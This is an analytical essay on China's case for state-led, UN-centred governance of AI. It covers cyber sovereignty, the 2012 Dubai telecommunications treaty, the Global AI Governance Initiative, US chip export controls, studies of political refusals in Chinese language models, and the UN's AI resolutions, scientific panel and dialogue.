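# China's case for state-led, UN-centred governance of AI

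## State-led rule-making and the doctrine of cyber sovereignty

China wants governments to write the international rules for artificial intelligence, with the United Nations at the centre and each state free to regulate AI at home as it sees fit. President Xi Jinping announced this position in October 2023 as the Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2026 China hosted the signing of the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Most of these ideas date from a long argument over who should run the internet.

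The debate over state-led rule-making is between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. In multilateral, or state-led, governance, governments negotiate and decide the rules, though they may consult others. In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society take part in deciding alongside governments.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, follows the multilateral model. Companies and universities can join in its work, but only member states vote, as the US Commerce Department official Lawrence Strickling stressed in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling* (2012). The usual example of the multistakeholder model is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers of machines. In 2012, however, the US government still decided who ran the body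 in charge of the internet's address system, a legacy of having paid for the network from which the internet grew, as the BBC explained in *Russia backtracks on internet governance proposals*. Until Washington gave up that role in 2016, governments that complained of unequal control could cite it as evidence.

### What a General Assembly resolution does

Much of the UN's work on AI takes the form of resolutions adopted by the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations to states, but the Assembly can bind them only on the UN's internal business, such as the budget and each member's share of it. A state therefore breaks no law by ignoring a resolution on AI, whereas a treaty binds the states that consent to it.

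The General Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted. There is no vote, so there is no record of who was in favour. Delegations often let a text through and then read out a statement about the parts they dislike. Consensus gives a resolution more political weight, but it is still only a recommendation.

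States can still cite resolutions for years, and principles that states repeat and act on may become customary law. The Assembly can also set up UN bodies by resolution. In November 2025 it set up the Global Mechanism this way, as a permanent forum on how states use information and communications technology (ICT), according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026).

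### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on matters such as how operators in different countries connect traffic and settle accounts. Supporters of the two models clashed over whether the new version should cover the internet.

Russia's first *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2012) claimed that states had a sovereign right to manage the internet within their national territory. Its revised *Proposals* (2012), filed four days later, opened by defining internet governance as something in which governments, the private sector and civil society all had a part. But the next clause gave "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the allotment of names and addresses, to member states alone. Another clause added a sovereign right to regulate the "national Internet segment", meaning the networks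 on a state's own territory.

A leaked joint draft listed China alongside Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan, the BBC reported. The backers held the draft back after the United States made its opposition clear. On 11 December, joined by Bahrain and Iraq, they filed a joint *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2012). The new text would let countries block some internet locations and take control of address allocation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* (2012).

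Little of this survived. The treaty in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) has no clause on internet addresses or national segments, and its first article excludes the content of communications. What remained were articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a separate, non-binding resolution recognising that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international internet governance.

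The United States still objected. Terry Kramer, the head of its delegation, gave the reasons in a press call whose transcript Tamanikaiwaimaro circulated as *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* (2012). Kramer thought it unclear which companies the treaty covered. He argued that spam is a form of content, so a government trying to curb it has a reason to look at messages, and he saw the same danger in the security article. He also objected that some governments had tried to take over naming and addressing, and that the resolution, binding or not, brought the ITU into internet governance after its secretary-general had said the conference would stay out. In a statement quoted in Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012), Kramer said that citizens, communities and the broader society should determine internet policy, rather than member states.

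The American Society of International Law counted 144 delegations with voting rights, of which 89 signed and 55 did not. China, Russia, Iran, Brazil and Indonesia signed, and the ITU's list of signatories also includes South Korea and Mexico. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the members of the European Union refused, and India and Kenya are also missing from the list. The delegations did not divide neatly into autocracies and democracies. A signature is also weak evidence of support for the Russian and Chinese clauses, because the most important ones had been removed by then.

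In the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, Secretary-General Hamadoun Touré pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those not yet online. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, estimated that the countries that refused to sign accounted for probably two-thirds of the telecommunications and internet economy. A majority of governments had therefore written rules for an industry that operated largely in countries outside the agreement. State-led rule-making has this problem wherever a minority of states holds most of the technology.

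The conference also somewhat weakened the claim that the multilateral model treats states equally, since giving each state one vote does not guarantee an equal say in drafting. The ITU had pledged to work by consensus, yet delegates settled a dispute over the preamble by vote. Strickling, an official whose side had just rejected the result, complained that only about twenty countries had seen the chairman's compromise text the day before it reached the full meeting.

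### Cyber sovereignty in China's own texts

In 2015, Xi Jinping gave the Chinese position its standard form at an internet conference that China hosts in Wuzhen. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015) names four principles: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. An official text that China Daily carried in November 2025 repeats them, so they remain current policy.

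Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that a state has the same authority over the internet within its borders as over its territory, free from outside interference. Xi derived it from the UN Charter, arguing that sovereign equality is a basic norm for all dealings between states and therefore applies in cyberspace too. Under the doctrine, each country may choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and may take part in international governance on an equal footing. In return, no country should seek "cyber hegemony", interfere in others' affairs or support online activity that undermines their security.

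Equality between states supports only part of China's case. It governs how governments treat each other, but does not settle how much freedom a government must leave its own citizens, or whether governments should decide technical questions. Xi addressed citizens' freedom under the heading of good order, calling freedom the purpose of order and order the guarantee of freedom. He also called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and listed internet companies, technical communities, non-government institutions and individual citizens among the participants, but he assigned the job of formulating the rules to "all countries".

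Xi did not define the term. China did so in a paper for the UN, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, dates to December 2021 on its page *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. The paper defines sovereignty in cyberspace as the "internal supremacy and external independence" that states enjoy over ICT infrastructure, entities and activities, and over the related data and information, within their territories.

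It then lists four rights:

- Independence: a state chooses its own path of cyber development, model of governance and internet policies.
- Equality: it takes part in global governance, and in writing international rules, on an equal footing.
- Jurisdiction: it may legislate, administer and judge.
- Defence: it may build up its security and take lawful measures, within the framework of the UN Charter, against infringement from outside.

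The obligations are also four:

- Non-infringement: a state must not enter another's networks without permission, or use ICT to spy on it.
- Non-intervention: it must not meddle in another's internal affairs or back separatists online.
- Due diligence: it must not knowingly let its territory serve for activities that harm another state's security.
- Protection: it must protect the lawful rights of those under its jurisdiction, and promote openness and freedom in cyberspace while ensuring order.

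Only the duty of protection runs to people. A state owes the others to fellow states, which can complain when somebody breaches them.

China holds that cyber sovereignty already binds states, so penetrating another country's networks without authorisation can be a wrongful act under international law. It also claims "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over ICT activities abroad that have a genuine and substantial connection to the state. *网络主权* (Sovereignty in Cyberspace), a companion text by Wuhan University, CICIR and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, makes the more modest claim that a state may seek judicial assistance from the country where the harmful activity took place.

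The doctrine is not purely a Chinese invention. The same institutions cite a UN summit declaration from Geneva, under which policy authority over public internet issues is the sovereign right of states, and reports from 2013 and 2015 in which UN expert groups accepted that sovereignty applies to what states do with ICT. The general principle therefore has wide backing, but that backing does not necessarily extend to how broadly China applies it.

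### What "digital sovereignty" adds

In July 2026 China brought a new term, "digital sovereignty", to the first plenary meeting of the Global Mechanism. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "another important principle after cyber sovereignty" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026). The ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) does not formally define the term, but it attaches to it the right of countries to choose their own path in developing digital technology, including AI, and the right to choose which AI technologies, products and services they use. The paper also says that nobody should force countries to take sides.

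In an earlier paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already paired cyber sovereignty with a country's right to choose its own path of digital development. The inclusion of technologies, products and services is new. Cyber sovereignty is about authority within a country's borders, while digital sovereignty is also about access to what lies outside them, which brings in export controls, supply chains that another government can cut, and pressure to buy from one camp.

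A government can fully control its own networks and still lose access to foreign AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US administration moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended access to them worldwide, as Tao and Sun recalled in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University extends sovereignty to include independent research and development and a country's autonomy over its data.

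It is unclear what duties the right to choose places on others. The right is of little use if the government of a product's maker forbids the sale. The ministry urges states to refrain from technological monopoly and "exclusionary arrangements", but does not say that they must permit exports, and such a duty would limit the supplier's own sovereignty. The right also belongs to the country, which in practice means its government, so a government exercises digital sovereignty whether it bans a foreign chatbot or licenses it.

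The 2026 wording is blunter than Xi's at Wuzhen about who should govern. It keeps the "participation of all stakeholders" under the leading role of government and adds that private-sector governance should not replace state governance.

### Three objections and a blocked news site

Hao Yeli, a retired major general of the Chinese army, defended the doctrine for foreign readers in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. Hao's paper, *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty*, answers the charges that cyber sovereignty splits the internet, conflicts with free expression and shuts out non-state actors.

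The answers depend on dividing cyberspace into three layers. At the bottom is physical infrastructure, where states should collectively give up some authority so that networks can connect. In the middle is the application layer of internet platforms and carriers, where the degree of control should suit local conditions. At the top is a small core of regime, law, political security and ideology, where the state's authority is exclusive.

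Suppose a foreign news site reports on corruption among a country's leaders, and the government orders local network operators to block the site.

On the splitting of the internet, Hao replies that limited sovereignty is compatible with a connected network, and even helps it, because it lets states take part in governance as equals. In the case of the news site, the claim of compatibility holds at the technical level, since the cables still carry traffic, the address system still works, and the site loads everywhere else. China accepted in 2021 that states should prevent the fragmentation of the internet, and a block like this one need not breach that duty if fragmentation means networks that cannot connect. But a reader inside the country may take fragmentation to mean that people on the same network can no longer read the same things, and in that sense every block splits the internet a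 little. Hao's layers allow any number of such blocks, because political content belongs to the core, where the state has to share nothing.

The reply to objections about free expression is that China was "forced" to build its firewalls. Hao cites worsening security and "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that have brought down several governments, and compares the firewall to an army that nobody would expect a country threatened by terrorism to dissolve. A more general argument is that freedom online needs a guarantor and self-discipline is not enough, so the state has to supply law. This argument works well for fraud or stolen data but fails for a blocked news site, where the government's own order limits the reader's freedom.

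China's 2021 wording allows states to stop overseas organisations from "fabricating and distorting facts" and spreading content that seriously damages national security and public interests. The blocking government decides what is accurate and what is serious, and China provides for no outside review, so a government could still block an overseas site for an accurate report on corruption. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets a test for such restrictions. It protects the freedom to receive information regardless of frontiers, and allows restrictions only where the law provides for them and they are necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security.

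A defender could argue that China's paper leaves room for that test, since it says states should respect international law when they exercise sovereignty. If it does, sovereignty alone no longer justifies the block, and the government has to show in each case that it was necessary. Hao does not make this argument, and instead promises that China will scale down the firewall as security, mutual trust, technology and the "maturity of democracy" improve. The promise has no date, and the state that runs the firewall judges whether the conditions are met.

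As for non-state actors, Hao says that governments are stakeholders too, and that companies, experts and communities should contribute what they know. China made a stronger argument in the *Chinese Contribution* to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened discussion forum, where it said that companies and NGOs in developing countries have limited strength, so people there must rely on their governments to press their interests abroad. This is a real difficulty for any forum where participants' influence depends on their staff and money. The argument is less helpful to readers of the blocked site, because the government that would represent them abroad is the one that blocked their access.

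Hao is also inconsistent about how much non-state actors can take part. One passage groups the application layer with the physical layer as areas where states can transfer authority and more stakeholders can join in. On the next page, Hao writes that the leading role of governments "must be ensured" at both the core and application levels. Internet platforms belong to the application layer, so the offer to non-state actors is firm only for infrastructure and technical standards. The engineers would still have a say in how the network connects, but the publisher and its readers would have none in the block.

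## The argument China makes about AI, premise by premise

Xi Jinping extended the doctrine to AI on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the secretary-general to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. That put it before every member state without asking any to adopt it. The Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Both texts are non-binding lists of proposals, eleven in the Initiative and thirteen in the Action Plan.

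### Four premises and a conclusion

China does not set the proposals out as an argument, but the clauses for one are there, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025):

1. Each state decides how AI is used within its borders, and foreign suppliers must obey its laws. Under the Initiative's second proposal, anyone providing AI to other countries should respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws".
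2. All states have an equal right to develop and use AI, and an equal say in its rules. The fourth proposal grants the right "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and the eleventh adds "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules".
3. Closed groups and one-sided export controls violate that equality. In the fourth proposal China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.
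4. Only the UN includes every state. The eleventh proposal supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and point 11 of the Action Plan makes the UN the "main channel".

The conclusion is that governments should agree the rules for AI through the UN.

The premise about the UN has the least textual support, since neither document explains why the UN is the right place to govern AI. China gave its reasons in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (June 2026), a State Council Information Office white paper on the international order in general. The white paper describes the UN as the most "comprehensive, representative and authoritative" international organisation and says that rules win wide recognition only if all countries take part equally in making them.

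The phrase "main channel" is also narrower than it looks. It appears in a point about the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, and it concerns digital governance as a whole. "Main" also does not mean "only", since Point 8 supports a role in technical standards for ISO and the IEC, which are outside the UN, as well as for the ITU. Still, the Action Plan goes further than the Initiative. In 2023 China supported talks about a possible institution, while in 2025 it chose where the work should happen and backed two bodies that the UN was then setting up, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) spoke more mildly of the UN's "important role" and also celebrated the founding of WAICO outside the UN.

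### What the Initiative adds to cyber sovereignty

Though it does not use the term "cyber sovereignty", the Initiative plainly inherits four of that idea's principles: obedience to local law, non-interference, respect for each country's own policies and an equal place in writing the rules. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs from the day of the launch, leaves out the proposal on sovereignty and local law.

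Other proposals are new. China wants a testing system based on risk levels, with AI managed by tier and category, and it wants AI that "always remains under human control". It also calls for open-source AI technology and help for developing countries.

In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for global standards for testing the risk levels of large models. Such standards would limit sovereignty, because a government that accepts a global test gives up part of its freedom to decide which models are safe enough. China has not explained what happens when a government disputes a result.

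"Human control" is ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his 2026 speech, Xi also mentioned loss of control specific to AI, which Arcesati believes he had not done before. This is closer to what safety researchers abroad worry about.

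Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with AI centres run with six regional groupings. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's approach lowers barriers for Chinese companies selling models abroad and raises costs for American ones. Their concern is US competitiveness, and a country short of engineers may reasonably take the training whatever the motive. Dependence is a more serious worry for the recipients. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". A country that gained trained staff but could no longer change supplier would be only partway to an equal right to develop AI.

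### A model without a supplier

Few governments would dispute the premise about local law for ordinary sales, because they already expect foreign companies to obey local law. The premise is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and use it however they like, including for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries for their mix of price and performance.

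Suppose a Chinese company posts a model online, and a student in Brazil downloads it and runs it on a university machine. Brazil can regulate the student and the university, so it keeps its authority within its borders. But the duty on foreign suppliers applies to nobody. The company sold nothing in Brazil, may not know about the download and cannot take the copy back. If publishing counts as supplying, the company has to obey every country's laws and the strictest government decides what everyone else may have, which would be hard to reconcile with China's call for open source.

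China's own answer so far is for the exporting country to control the technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad. Days later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

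A check of this kind might keep a dangerous model from leaving China. It gives Brazil no control, because Beijing decides whether to release the model and neither government can recall the copies afterwards. The Action Plan already allowed for such a check, since it promised the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

### Censorship that travels with the model

Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% and BaiChuan 60%, while no American model refused more than 3%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate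 whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

Understanding what this means for users elsewhere requires separating a model's general caution from its caution about China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 English requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. The model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

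Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries, so American companies also treat China as a special case, though far less than Chinese companies do. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries was much smaller, and the Chinese models dodged more questions without openly refusing. Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals.

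Restrictions in a model's parameters follow it abroad, but a filter on the company's servers does not. DeepSeek's R1 has both, and outside groups have partly removed the built-in restrictions by retraining or editing the model, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies building on Chinese models could inadvertently spread the censorship, and their customers would have even less reason to suspect it.

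None of this necessarily violates the text of the Initiative. Suppliers have to obey local law, and few countries have a law requiring a chatbot to answer questions about Chinese dissidents. China does oppose using AI "for the purposes of manipulating public opinion", but a company that trained its model to satisfy a regulator in Beijing can deny having that purpose. If Chinese regulation is behind the refusals, however, they conflict with the principle behind the clause, because a rule about speech in China limits what people in another country can find out, and that country has not agreed to it. Its government could respond with a law, for instance one requiring suppliers to disclose such restrictions, though a government that censors the same subjects might prefer not to.

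A defender of China can reply that every model reflects its maker's outlook. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found ideological differences between regions and languages, and even among American models. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks American models are neutral, but it does not apply to restrictions that a government orders, because only those extend a state's authority beyond its border.

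### Chip controls and the equal right to develop AI

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 on security grounds, saying China could use them to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military planning and carry out surveillance that violates human rights. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule aimed at computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Companies would need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

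Whether the controls violate an equal right to develop AI depends on what that right means. If it means only that no state may forbid another to build AI, the controls don't violate it, since China remains free to build with its own chips. They do violate a right of every state to buy what it needs, but such a right would limit the supplier's sovereignty, a difficulty that digital sovereignty also raises. The Initiative's wording falls between these two readings, because it condemns groups and barriers that obstruct other countries. The American controls are meant to obstruct, but Washington argues that they target military use and that a chip sold for a civilian data centre can train a military model just as well.

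China's best example is the five countries in the November rule. Their companies would need Washington's permission to buy chips because of what customers from other countries might do with the chips. An equal say in the rules should mean at least that these five countries are consulted.

Xi answered the security reason itself in 2026 by saying that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and the June white paper contains the same complaint about technology in general. By objecting to "overstretching", China concedes that some security controls are legitimate, but it offers no test for telling which. Its own export proposal also rests on national security. Xinhua published *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) five days after the export proposal.

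China's proposal is less severe than Washington's June order on Anthropic's models, because it leaves online access open and the order cut it off. But in both cases one government decides alone what the rest of the world may have. A ban on all unilateral controls would therefore rule out China's proposal too. A more defensible rule would let a state restrict exports if it could show others that the restriction was necessary and did little harm to third countries. That would require a shared procedure for judging such claims, which neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan proposes.

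China's objection to closed groups is weaker than its objection to export controls, because governments that agree rules among themselves take nothing from outsiders unless outsiders have to follow those rules to trade.

### Can the UN do the job?

The UN comes closer to including every state than any rival forum, though Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has no seat. But membership doesn't guarantee influence. The white paper describes the UN's representation as "critically inadequate" and calls for more seats for developing countries on the Security Council, where China is one of five permanent members with a veto. The premise is easiest to defend if it refers to the General Assembly, where members have equal votes.

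One objection is that consensus among so many governments is too slow for AI. China partly agrees. The white paper acknowledges that multilateral agendas are often "discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented", and blames countries that shirk their obligations. China defends inclusion on the grounds that rules made by a few lack recognition and a solid legal basis. National laws can also fill the gap while talks continue. This is a fair reply for broad principles, such as non-discrimination, that will not date quickly. It is much less convincing for safety tests that need revising with each generation of models. The Action Plan seems to allow for this, since it stresses industry's role in "accelerating" technical standards, but the General Assembly can do less of the work as the required pace increases.

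Another objection is that most UN members have no frontier AI to regulate. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) observes that computing power, data and talent are heavily concentrated. The few states and companies that build the most advanced systems could agree on limits faster alone, and no agreement will restrain them if they stay out. China answers that a select few developed nations must not dominate global governance. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina adds that offers of protection against exclusion probably carry weight in most countries, which have no frontier labs.

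Those countries will live with the effects of AI, so they have a strong claim to be heard. But being heard does not enable them to enforce anything, as the 2012 telecommunications treaty showed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a compromise. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, other states obtained changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the result the next year. Builders of frontier AI could likewise negotiate a draft first and then bring it to the UN. However, the nuclear treaty worked by giving five states rights that it denied to all the others, and China's demand for "equal rules" would exclude a similar bargain for AI.

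### Why governments should decide

If all four premises hold, no state may be left out of making the rules. But a body that gave votes to companies, engineers and civil society as well as to every government would also meet that condition. To conclude that governments should lead, China needs the further premise that governments represent their people, so that everyone is represented once every government has a seat.

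This premise has some merit. Nobody elected the companies that build AI, and advocacy groups answer to their members and donors. Governments can also pass and enforce laws, so rules they reject will have little effect on their territory. That is a good reason to require their consent, but not to deny others a vote.

But the UN seats whoever governs a country, usually without asking whether the people chose them, so a seat is evidence of control over a state rather than of a mandate. A Shanghai resident who wanted to petition the government about its AI policy could well find that Chinese models refuse to help. Liu and colleagues found frequent refusals even for collective action in support of a government. The further premise is therefore a stronger argument against companies, whose claim to represent the public is weak, than against civil society, which may be the only voice for people whose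 government does not listen to them.

Both texts invite participants from outside government. In the Initiative, China welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to "jointly promote" the governance of AI, and encourages "active involvement from multiple stakeholders" in reaching consensus. The Action Plan gives stakeholders mostly practical tasks, such as speeding up digital infrastructure, developing the technology and spreading its use. Point 13 is headed "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", but under it companies hold dialogues, think tanks set up forums, and researchers and developers stay in touch with governance departments. Neither text gives anyone outside government a vote, though neither expressly reserves the decision for governments. China explicitly put governments in the lead only in its position paper of July 2026.

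## What the United Nations has agreed, and what it has not

China put its argument to other governments in 2024 by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning help with the infrastructure, training, technology and institutions that a country needs to develop, use and regulate AI. The Assembly adopted it as Resolution 78/311 without a vote on 1 July. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, reports over 140 co-sponsors and claims that the text "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative. The claim is fair for the principles about development, but most of the other principles are missing from the resolution or much weaker in it.

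### Resolution 78/311 beside the Initiative

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is worded differently from the Initiative on four points that matter to China's argument.

| Subject | The Initiative (2023) | Resolution 78/311 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers should respect it and "strictly abide by" local laws | No mention; help should fit "national needs, policies and priorities" |
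| Access to AI | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" | "equal opportunities", "while respecting intellectual property rights" |
| Trade barriers | Opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law"; a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| The UN | Talks on an international institution to govern AI | A "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |

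Only equal opportunities survived from the Initiative's formula on equality. If every country had a right to develop AI, others might have a duty not to obstruct it. The clause on equal opportunities, which also protects intellectual property, creates no such duty. The Assembly encouraged technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can still refuse to share it.

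China can read the clause on trade as covering American chip controls, and Washington can accept the clause because it regards those controls as lawful.

The clause on the UN's central role is easy to misquote because it concerns development cooperation, which is broadly aid, not AI governance. On AI itself, the Assembly recognised only that the UN has "an important role to play" in capacity-building.

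Other governments could find their own priorities in the text. It calls for "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights" and for "multi-stakeholder collaboration" on capacity-building, and it excludes military AI. China held four rounds of consultations. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Assembly that China had "actively taken on board the reasonable views and suggestions" of other members. The Xinhua report does not list them, so it is unclear whether China dropped a clause on sovereignty or never proposed one.

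Some supporters have since read more into the resolution than it contains. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024), written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, says the resolution calls for international frameworks and agreements on AI governance. The only frameworks in the resolution are voluntary ones for capacity-building.

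The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia and India, went further in September 2025. Its leaders declared that all countries have an "equal right to develop and use AI" and cited the resolution as support, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In a separate declaration on AI, which lists nine member states but not India, leaders backed a central role for the UN in "AI decision-making". Repeated declarations of the equal right could in time help make it customary law.

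### The American resolution that came first

The United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, Resolution 78/265. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with backing from more than 120 other members, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China's resolution reaffirms Resolution 78/265 and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

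The American resolution dealt with regulation more directly. In it, the Assembly encouraged states and stakeholders to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", as IISD reported. The US representative argued that the international community must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Neither resolution gave the UN any power to govern AI.

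China built on the easy agreement over capacity-building by putting forward a plan for it later in 2024. With Zambia, it leads the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal caucus of UN members. The two countries co-hosted the meeting recorded in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. A government can join this work for the training without taking any view on cyber sovereignty, so the size of the group is poor evidence of support for that doctrine.

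### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members decided in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a recurring dialogue on AI governance. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

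The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China together can hold at most four of the 40 seats.

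The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss subjects including safety, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source models, and two co-chairs write a summary.

China's requests are hard to separate from those of the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries it works with. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed sovereignty, equity and capacity-building and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". The word "sovereignty" does not appear in this resolution either. The European Union had prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a multistakeholder Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

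However, the outcome is close to China's model in who makes the decisions. Companies and civil society can speak at the Dialogue, but only governments negotiate agreed text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, taking stakeholders' contributions into account. Those understandings feed into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

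Negotiators excluded military AI in stages over successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The second revision mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. The third revision adopted the exclusion from Resolution 78/311, which covered the resolution itself. By the fourth revision, dated 17 July 2025, the exclusion also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and it stayed in the final text.

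The two new UN bodies exclude military AI, which other UN forums cover. This leaves a gap in China's case, because the new bodies cannot examine the United States' military reasons for its chip controls.

### "Not a matter for the U.N. to dictate"

The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass but began criticizing its results within a month. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States also told the Assembly's disarmament committee that year that efforts to control AI through the UN are "counterproductive" and that "AI governance must respect national sovereignty".

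In February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission added that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the Star Tribune reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

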